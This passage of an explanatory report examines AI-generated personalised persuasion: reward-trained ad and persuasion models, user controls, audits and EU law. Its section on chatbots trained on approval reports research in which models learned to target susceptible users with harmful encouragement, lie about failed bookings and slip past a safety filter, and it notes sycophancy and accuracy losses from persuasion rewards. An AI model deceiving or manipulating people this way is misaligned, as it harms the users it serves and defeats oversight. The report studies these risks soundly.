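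They started with about seven million pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their main text. From these, a reward model learned to give each text a score, *r*. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the first text has the higher click rate:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the reward model scores two texts 1.2 and 0.8, the first should win about 60% of the time. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the winner 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. The team then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write higher-scoring text, with penalties for excessive length and for moving too far from the earlier model. After too many training steps, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model and a small set of human judgements to choose a version from before that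 point.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad versions. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The paper's standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this gain, so the true gain could be much smaller than 6.7%.

AdLlama was given the advertiser's original text and rewarded based on the combined clicks of thousands of people, so it did not tailor ads to individual viewers. Xu and colleagues, who built JD.com's *Design Your Ad* prototype, criticise earlier generators for learning from average clicks in this way, because doing so ignores differences in taste. Yet Meta's result with AdLlama shows that a company can increase responses without knowing anything about the person reading.

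Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad versions, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. Viewers may also have seen the same wording less often. *RELATE* (2026) describes "text fatigue", in which repeating an advertisement to the same person lowers its click rate.

*Interactor* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write descriptions for search advertisements. In a newer test than Meta's, covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million views, it raised advertising revenue by 0.74%. The two results are only loosely comparable because the tests used different measures and baselines. The *Interactor* system also has a separate ranking model that chooses a combination of text and images for each viewer, so a company can train the writing model on everyone's reactions and use the ranking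 model for tailoring.

### Training on changes of opinion

Hackenburg and Tappin's team also tested training, so its effect can be compared with that of tailoring. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for open models and made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Training models to copy about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect.

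For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points. The team suspects that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

| Change | Points added to the shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 |
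| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

These gains come from separate comparisons, so they cannot simply be added up. Training on reactions clearly added more than personal data did for the open models. For commercial models, both added well under one point. A company that starts with a polished model might gain little from either.

Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information cut its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all conditions.

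The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the team told one model to use invented information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a speaker's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the speaker had made things up, which suggests that audiences do little to correct the problem. A reward based only on changed opinions would therefore do little to discourage errors.

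### Chatbots trained on approval

Training can also produce tailoring that nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from clues in their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave the others good advice.

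The safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of it. In another setting, a chatbot learned to lie about failed travel bookings. After the team used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users) showed no change in the chatbot that targeted the 2%.

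This was an early warning from a simulation in which language models played the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. It showed that a chatbot trained on a reward could learn to single out susceptible people, but not that a deployed product had done so.

Meta later trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people left on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They combined this model with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, giving predicted Love reactions a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

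The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When love reactions were given too much weight, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety also fell in offline tests, partly because people seldom give love reactions to refusals, even justified ones. These effects are much milder than those in the simulation, but we cannot tell from a higher overall reaction rate whether the chatbot treated some users differently.

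People may also approve of answers that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. When beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement, and Claude rarely made things up. The flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than usual, so training on those ratings could reinforce the problem. The study does not show that such training caused the behaviour, or how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

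It also found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted sending them. A reward based on a rating of the draft would not reflect that regret.

### How long the effects last

In Meta's advertising test, people clicked about two more times per thousand views, but the test does not show that they bought more or came to want different things. Most persuasion experiments also measure only an immediate response, people's opinions within minutes of the conversation, though some have contacted people again later.

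In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted 2,782 people a median of ten months after their conversations. AI had initially moved their opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

The effect on behaviour faded as well. In the same project, AI persuasion raised the average donation to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

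The effects of shorter conversations can fade faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested a five-minute chat intended to make Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans. Most of the effect had disappeared a week later among the 924 of 1,104 participants who returned.

Not every study finds this decline. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that participants became more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the gain was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgements still present after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants. The subject may matter, since people hear competing arguments about politics every day and may rarely return to the moral cases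 in an experiment. Two weeks is also a short time, and even the political effects had not disappeared after a month.

A single opinion rating or click is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference shift. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to check whether people still chose differently long after the attempts to influence them had ended.

Even if the effect of one message fades, a platform can send another. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the platform repeats the conversation monthly and each one adds another 10 points, the total after each is 10, then 14, then 15.6, approaching 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7. If the conversations stop, the shift fades. This calculation assumes that people respond as strongly to the tenth attempt as to the first, which text fatigue makes doubtful for advertisements. None of these persuasion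 experiments tested the assumption by repeating the same attempt every month.

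## Can users notice the steering and redirect it?

A person who wants to contest an influence without outside help has to notice it, know of something to compare it with, and be able to refuse it. An ordinary shop page usually lets shoppers do all three. An assistant that describes three shoes, or a platform that commissions a video for worried runners, makes each of these harder. But software that understands language lets shoppers tell it what to show, which older recommenders seldom did.

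### Nudges that adjust to each person

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a way of arranging options that makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others or much changing what they cost. A cafeteria that puts salad in front of the lasagne nudges its customers. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that recommenders also nudge people, by choosing which information stands out, but far more flexibly. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which tracks each car and calculates a new route when the driver ignores a direction. Yeung calls guidance like this a hypernudge, because it keeps adjusting to the person's behaviour and to patterns across all users.

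Every new route still serves the driver, however, because the driver picked the destination. In a shop that rewards its software for revenue, the operator sets the goal. A shopper who ignores the $170 pair may next see it in another colour, then in a video of a runner their own age, and the system can use each refusal to adjust its next attempt.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. One of their examples, which Brown retells, is a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people felt anxious or useless. Knowing this could help advertisers choose when to show them ads. Secrecy matters in their view because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account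 when they decide.

By this test, the unlabelled pitches in the Princeton experiments were probably manipulative for most readers, since few noticed them. The labelled pitches are harder to classify, because the warning disclosed the persuasion but did not clearly weaken it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This is fair, since a reader who fell for one pitch about a novel can still run their own life. It would be better to test whether people who use such systems for months get worse at noticing steering, comparing options and refusing suggestions. None of the shopping experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

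### How fitted content weakens each condition

People often notice an influence by comparing what they each saw. Two shoppers who search the same shop can see that it ordered the shoes differently for each of them, because the shoes and their descriptions are the same. If an assistant writes a separate paragraph for each shopper, neither has a standard version to check it against. This is less of a problem when a platform makes one video for many people, as Kuaishou does, but viewers still can't see the predicted interests the video was based on.

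Users keep more alternatives when generated content advertises a product that exists outside it. A shopper who sees an advertisement for a shoe can look up the shoe's weight, its price elsewhere and what other buyers thought. When a generated video is itself the product, there is no original to compare it with.

People can nearly always refuse, but they may have to refuse repeatedly. If a shopper has a 5% chance of giving in to each new version of an advertisement, independently of the others, an advertiser with three filmed versions has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. With 20 generated versions, the chance is 64%. It would be higher if the versions improved with feedback, and lower if the shopper grew tired of the product.

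Fitted content therefore weakens all three conditions but doesn't remove any of them. It weakens them most for someone who uses one assistant to find products, compare them and check the claims, because a single operator then controls both the influence and the means of noticing it.

Companies usually answer such worries with a notice and a request for consent. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year, and adds that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. An honest notice may also make the steering less effective. For example, fewer customers might take the salad if the cafeteria put up a sign explaining why it comes first.

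### Arranging what people can see

Yeung thinks the problem is more fundamental than whether users consented. Liberal political theory treats people as independent choosers, so it gives little basis for objecting once a company has disclosed a technique and users have agreed to it. Some scholars of technology and surveillance reply that people's surroundings, including software, help form their wishes.

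The French philosopher Michel Foucault similarly looked for power in how institutions arrange what people can see and do, as well as in laws and orders. His best-known example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Yeung contrasts this discipline with algorithmic control, which is more seductive because it works by changing what each person sees and doesn't need people to fear being watched.

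This view explains ranking better than a theory of deception does. According to figures Yeung quotes, the average Facebook user could have seen about 1,500 posts a day but looked at about 300. The other 1,200 could go unseen without anyone lying to the user. The view fits generated feeds even better, because the operator influences what content exists as well as how it is ranked.

When a shopping assistant writes that a shoe's foam relieves tired legs, the shopper can ask for evidence, show the sentence to a physiotherapist or complain about it. A list of results contains no such claim to challenge. In this respect, a written pitch is easier to contest than a ranking, provided that someone keeps a copy.

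The Foucauldian view also makes it hard to tell a good arrangement from a bad one. Every feed arranges what people see, including one that follows its user's instructions exactly. To judge a feed, we also need to know whose goal it serves and whether the user can change that goal.

### Telling a feed what to show

The best argument for language-based recommenders is that users can tell them what clicks don't reveal. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. They might enjoy videos like the second one, hate-watch them or think them a waste of time, or they might have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. A recommender that only counts seconds can't distinguish these cases, but the user can explain the reason to one that understands language. They can also state what philosophers call second-order desires, which are desires about what to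 want, such as wanting to be less drawn to gossip.

A system that makes content could do more with such a request than a ranking system can. If a runner asks for calm training videos with no talk of injuries and the catalogue has none, a generator could make one. The runner could also ask an assistant to argue against its own recommendation. Even a very short instruction can help, as asking chatbots for a table did. If people routinely gave such instructions and systems followed them, steering could become easier to contest than it was under ranking.

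OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes "a new class of recommender algorithms" for the Sora app's feed, which users could instruct in ordinary language. The app was also designed to ask users periodically about their wellbeing and offer to adjust the feed. By default, the feed favoured people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user's own creations. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimising for time spent.

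In *Sora 2*, a blog post about the app, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the standard that most users, looking back over six months, should feel Sora had made their lives better. He said detailed instructions in natural language would come eventually, so the feed probably handled only simpler ones at launch.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) promised that users could tell the algorithm exactly what they were in the mood for. But it also listed requests to see less of something as one of many signals the ranking might use, along with likes, remixes, general location and, unless the user turned it off, ChatGPT history. OpenAI decided how much each signal counted. Neither of OpenAI's descriptions of the feed reports how many people gave instructions or how closely the feed followed them. The app closed less than three months after the second description was published.

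A feed can also follow a user's instruction and still steer the user. Suppose the shopper rules out anything over $100, which leaves 15 of 40 shoes. The shop can comply fully and still show first whichever of the 15 earns it the most money, and describe it in the most flattering words. To stop this, the shopper would have to change the reward the shop uses to choose among the 15.

Many people never use the controls they have. Brown cites research in which many users saw no value in them, but notes that this research covered existing controls, such as "See fewer posts like this", and may not apply to conversation.

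### A feed that makes the first suggestion

People may ignore controls because they don't know what to ask for. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 regular users of Chinese content apps, all of whom sometimes found their feeds repetitive. Eight just kept scrolling. Only three marked posts as "not interested", and one of them complained that more posts of the same kind took their place.

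Xie and Qi, who work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, built a prototype called Red-Rec that offers to adjust the feed before the user asks. After the user scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, a language model summarizes the feed and the user's behavior, for example that 75% of the posts are about food and fashion but the user tends to pause on travel posts. It also offers a few replies to click, such as less food or a surprise, and a text box. After at most one follow-up question, the system starts replacing 20–30% of the posts at each refresh.

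The Red-Rec study tested 28 people, using feeds that were about 80% devoted to two or three topics. Everyone tried a plain feed and a feed with search. Half then used Red-Rec, while the others used a chat panel in which they had to start the conversation.

| | Plain feed | Search | Waiting chat | Red-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics browsed in 15 minutes | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds until a rarely shown topic | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
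| Used the tool within five minutes | – | 71% | 50% | 100% |

Of the seven people who had not opened the chat within five minutes, four said they didn't know what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. The sample is small, but it suggests that an empty text box is a weak safeguard, even for people researchers have just invited to change their feed.

The other results are weaker evidence of Red-Rec's merits. Red-Rec itself adds new topics to the feed, so people were almost bound to browse more of them. The comparison also can't show whether the benefit came from the system speaking first, the clickable replies or the gradual mixing.

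Red-Rec could also be used to steer users. The operator's model writes the replies they can choose from, and the system earns a larger reward when they click on the new content. Users seemed ready to accept its observations about them. One had not noticed pausing on outdoor posts until the system mentioned it, then decided they wanted hiking and camping content. Red-Rec's users also reported a stronger sense of agency than the chat group, although the system had led them. The study did not test what would happen if an observation were false, or if a platform chose it because travel companies pay well for advertising.

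Brown describes a similar risk through an imagined user, Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious posts. Farah concludes that she behaves like a conservative, but the system may only have used her neighbourhood to choose the posts. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices. But Gamba and colleagues report that explanations from automated investment advisers sometimes raised customers' trust without improving their understanding.

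### Agents that filter on the user's behalf

People who don't trust an operator's controls could put other software between themselves and the platform. Brown discusses two proposals. "Middleware" is an outside service that re-sorts a feed, such as a filter from a group of universities that vouches for news sources. An "attention guardian" is a language-model agent that learns what someone wants and fetches it, so they don't have to open the platform. For the shopper, such an agent could read an assistant's three paragraphs, discard the praise, look up the shoes the assistant left out and return a table of prices and weights.

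A filter like this works without the user having to remember it, and the use of ad blockers suggests that people want one. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

They also draw a warning from the history of ad blocking. Early blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of ads to block that anyone could copy and change. In 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through ads that met its standards, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. In 2019, Google, which sells advertising, announced limits on extensions for its Chrome browser. Extensions had been able to inspect each request as it happened, but under the new design they give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance.

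Google cited security and speed as reasons for the change, and developers disagree about how much it weakened ad blocking. Firefox kept the older design, and a full-strength blocker still runs there. As the browser's owner, Google decided what ad blockers could do, though it did not ban them.

Generated persuasion is harder to filter than ordinary advertising. EasyList can block ads because many people receive them from the same addresses, but a sales pitch inside one person's answer has no separate address to block. A filter has to judge what the text means, which takes a capable language model. SafeGEO showed that misleading product pages can fool such models. The filter also can't recover what the platform left out. Gamba and colleagues note that browser extensions can re-sort a feed but can't see which other items the platform considered.

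If platforms own the agents, they can lock users in. Many agents connect to outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to a foundation. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, make up the foundation's governing board, and user groups have no formal standing. Anyone can propose changes to the standard or run their own software on it, but most agents run on a provider's servers, and the provider decides which services they can reach. A provider that sells advertising could build an agent that blocks rivals' pitches and lets its own through. Shops can also block outside agents, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse.

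Gamba and colleagues want outsiders to be able to read records of what agents do, people to be free to run their own agents, and providers to owe users a legal duty like that of investment advisers. They base this on the history of four older technologies, though agents may not develop the same way. The rules for agents are still new, so changing them now should be easier than it was for browsers.

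### Limiting the shift by watching less

A user can also resist steering by consuming less. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, recommended content pulls a person's opinion away from its starting point, *x*₀. When the person skips an item, their opinion moves part of the way back:

$$x_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,x_0 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,x_{k-1}$$

The person enjoys watching but dislikes ending up changed. If every item is equally enjoyable, their score over *K* items is

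$$U = \lambda \times (\text{share of items watched}) - (1-\lambda) \times |x_K - x_0|$$

where λ is the weight they put on enjoyment. Take the earlier example of someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Each skipped item removes 57% of whatever shift remains. The table compares three habits once they have settled into a pattern.

| Habit | Shift after each break | Largest shift | Score if λ = 0.3 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
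|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everything | 0.86 (no breaks) | 0.86 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
| Watch two, skip two | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Stop watching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking breaks gives the best score in both cases, although someone who cared mostly about enjoyment would do better to watch everything. The score measures the shift only at the end of a break. Just after the second video, someone who takes breaks has shifted almost as much as someone who never stops, so a purchase or a vote then would reflect nearly the full influence.

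The mathematical results assume that people can tell how far they have drifted, which is doubtful, and that the platform keeps recommending the same thing. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave the case of a platform that adjusts its recommendations as opinions shift to future work. If a viewer was pulling away, a generator might make milder videos, closer to the viewer's own position, and so move them in steps too small to notice.

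Some evidence suggests that people will limit themselves if they have a tool that helps. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that offered people screen-time limits they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. But people in the model need to know how far their opinions have moved, and a phone that counts minutes can't show them that.

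## Can researchers, regulators and courts examine content made for one person?

Someone who cannot tell that a system is steering them may still have some protection if other people can examine and challenge it. Outsiders have studied ranking systems for years, mainly by recording what the systems show. They developed their methods for catalogues, in which each item is the same for everyone who opens it.

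### How outsiders audit a ranking system

An auditor can set up test accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether they browse cheap or expensive shoes, and compare what each receives. This is easy when the items come from a catalogue. If two accounts each see 50 videos and 30 are the same, their feeds overlap by 60%. If a platform generated every video separately, the overlap could be zero even if both accounts got the same sales argument. The auditor would then have to compare the videos' meanings, usually with the help of a language model, which makes some mistakes.

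Random variation also matters more, because an assistant may answer the same account differently each time. Suppose it recommends the $170 shoe first in 30% of one group's requests and 40% of the other's. An auditor would need about 350 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Other audits rely on data that volunteers donate, for instance through a browser extension that records what they see. When the items are public, the extension can save links for researchers to open later. For an assistant's reply, it has to save the whole text, including whatever the volunteer revealed about their health or money.

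A panel of volunteers is also unlikely to catch any particular item made for only a few people. The table is for a hypothetical panel of 10,000 typical volunteers on a platform with 100 million users.

| People who saw the item | Chance that at least one volunteer saw it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.01% |

The panel can still measure how common a practice is. If 300 of 10,000 donated sales pitches contain a false claim, roughly 3% of all pitches probably do, even if no two are alike. But researchers could not tell from one false pitch how many other people received something similar. Videos that many viewers see, like Kuaishou's, are easier to trace.

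The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online services to keep advertisement archives, which are public databases of the ads they have shown. Under Article 39, each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for the ad, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The entry must stay available for a year after the ad last ran.

ByteDance's advertising titles, written for 256 groups, would fit into such an archive. If a platform made a separate video for each viewer, the archive would hold millions of entries, each seen by one person. Article 39 also bars archives from including viewers' personal data, and an ad about one shopper's sore knees may itself be personal data. A platform might publish a template instead, but outsiders would then not see which claims the model added for each viewer.

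The platform's own records are the most complete source. For a ranking system, they can list which items each person saw, where they appeared and what response the model predicted. Catalogues change quickly, and TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that more than half of the recommended content in Instagram feeds is less than a day old. Still, an investigator can usually use an item's number to open the item later. A generated reply has no such number, so the record has to contain the reply itself. Asking the model again may produce different words, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

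### Why generated content can leave better records

If Kuaishou's system made a video frightening runners about their knees, the company could keep the predicted IDs that prompted it, the script, the agents' plans, the revisions and the reward scores. Nobody can look up why a human creator made such a video, or which other openings the creator considered.

Rejected drafts would be especially useful to auditors. A shopping assistant might choose among several drafts by their predicted effect, as a chatbot in the political persuasion experiments did. If it kept rejecting accurate drafts in favour of misleading ones, an auditor could see that the system was being rewarded for misleading people, whatever the company intended. An auditor can also rerun a model with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human creator.

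Storage is a small obstacle for text. A billion two-kilobyte replies fit on a two-terabyte hard drive. A billion short videos of two megabytes each would need a thousand times as much space. A company could instead keep each video's script, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) and recreate the video on request. That works only if it also keeps the model and software that made the video.

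These records help outsiders only if the company keeps them and lets someone look. Privacy law gives companies a good reason to delete conversations, and a company that expects trouble has a worse one. An auditor would need:

- the output as the person saw it, with the time and the model version
- the personal data, predicted interests and operator's instructions that went into it
- the products and drafts that the system considered and dropped
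- the reward formula, with the scores of the kept and rejected drafts
- the results of relevant A/B tests
- a way to run the system on invented users.

A model's own explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for any of these, because it is one more piece of generated text.

### A test that changes only the operator's goal

With that access, an auditor could test for steering directly. Suppose the auditor invents 200 shoppers, each with a fixed history, budget and set of answers. All of them use the same catalogue. The assistant serves each one many times with the goal of meeting the shopper's stated needs, and many times with the goal of raising revenue. The effect of the goal is

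$$\Delta = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{u=1}^{200}\big[\bar m(u, \text{revenue}) - \bar m(u, \text{needs})\big]$$

where *m̄* is the average of some measurement over the repeated runs for shopper *u*. It could be the price of the first recommendation, or how often that recommendation breaks a firm requirement. The Princeton results suggest another measure, which is how much more often the assistant warns shoppers about the less profitable products.

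The auditor should also run two batches with the needs goal to see how much results vary by chance. If the average price of the first recommendation is $112 in one batch and $114 in the other, but $139 with the revenue goal, chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

The auditor can then change the goals of the search tool and the language model separately. Here are some invented results for the average price:

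| | Language model serves needs | Language model serves revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool serves needs | $113 | $128 |
| Search tool serves revenue | $121 | $139 |

In this example, the language model's goal adds between $15 and $18, and the search tool's goal adds between $8 and $11. The auditor could also hold the language model's recommended products constant to isolate the effect of its wording.

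A company can change an instruction in seconds, but a goal trained into the model is harder to remove. Auditors could compare the model before and after reward training. Companies often have both versions, as Meta did when it tested AdLlama against its imitation model. A company might give auditors a system that behaves better than the one people use, so auditors should compare its outputs with records of real conversations.

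This test measures what the system does, and only an experiment with people can show whether they choose differently. Outsiders can already run a weaker version by giving public models different instructions, much as the Princeton team did, but they cannot learn from this which goal a live shop is using.

### What EU law covers in December 2026

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A stand-alone assistant has these duties only if it qualifies as such a platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more generally. The table shows how the two laws apply to a system that picks an existing item's identifier, one that writes a pitch and one that generates the item. Some entries in the table are interpretations that no court has confirmed.

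| Rule | Applies | Identifier | Written pitch | Generated item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 (recommender settings) | Now | Yes | Choice of product, probably not the wording | Choice of item, probably not its production |
| Articles 34 and 35 (risks) | Now | Yes | Yes, on a very large service | Yes, on a very large service |
| Article 39 (ad archive) | Now | If it selects a paid ad | If it is part of a paid ad | If it is a paid ad |
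| Article 40 (data access) | Now | Yes | Yes, if records exist | Yes, if records exist |
| AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Since 2 February 2025 | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Since 2 August 2026, with a later date for marking by older systems | No | Yes | Yes |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not use profiling. Both rules are about how a system selects and orders information, so a company could argue that they do not cover how an assistant describes a product. A system with profiling switched off could still use sentences it had learned from everyone's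 clicks.

Articles 34 and 35 are more flexible. They require the largest services to assess the risks of their systems every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The services must then reduce the risks they find, which include harm to consumer protection, public health, children and mental wellbeing. The companies do these assessments themselves, though Article 37 requires an independent audit each year.

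These assessments are also the first point of entry for examining AI embedded in a very large platform under the AI Act, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. However, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A regulator who found evidence of manipulation in a platform's risk file might therefore have to obtain it again to enforce the AI Act.

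Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives outsiders the most useful powers. It lets regulators require the largest services to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of "their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems". That wording is broad enough to include a video generator and its reward.

Researchers have two routes to company data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. They can apply to a company for data that is already public, such as posts. Vetted researchers can also obtain internal data through a regulator to study risks to the EU. An assistant's private replies never appear in public data, so a study of assistants would normally need the vetted route. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure for vetted access. Its examples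 of suitable data include records of what individual users saw, data used for personalisation and the results of A/B tests.

This comes close to the auditor's list above, but a company that does not have the requested data can ask a regulator to change the request. Article 40 therefore gives researchers little help with a reply that nobody saved. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who helped prepare the scheme, found that significant practical barriers to access remained.

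Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The company does not need to have intended to distort people's decisions, which matters for systems that learn to steer people during training. But a pitch that leads a reader to a different novel would almost certainly not cause significant harm, and neither would most pitches that lead someone to buy overpriced shoes. The Act's recitals also exclude ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

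Article 50 has a lower threshold because it deals with disclosure. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Exceptions include minor editing. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for missing that deadline at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's writing.

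The marks should help auditors count generated items, including the realistic ones that Kapwing's TikTok count missed, but they do not show which interests a video was made for or what reward shaped it. Even when a "Sponsored" label revealed the commercial aim in the Princeton experiment, the pitch kept most of its effect.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices, whether a person or a model writes the pitch. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive that contains these bans with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the bans and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply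 only 12 months after the law came into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a video generated only to keep someone watching, even in a feed that sells nothing.

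The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would cover any trader with an online interface, including a shop too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. One misleading paragraph in a chat may not count as part of an interface, but the existing ban on misleading practices would cover it anyway.

The proposal would also ban profiling-based advertising that uses sensitive personal data, or that targets someone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. Health data is sensitive under EU privacy law, so an ad based on a record of a shopper's sore knees could be illegal. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising does not include it. Advertisers could therefore still target people based on a guess that they were lonely or short of money, unless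 another rule prevented it.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and a recent one on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let adults turn these features off. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

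Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies will cite the off switch to defend manipulation. The switch would also depend on people finding and using it, and many people in the Red-Rec study did not do that with the waiting chat. Turning off autoplay also does not change the reward that determines the next video's content.

### American lawsuits and Section 230

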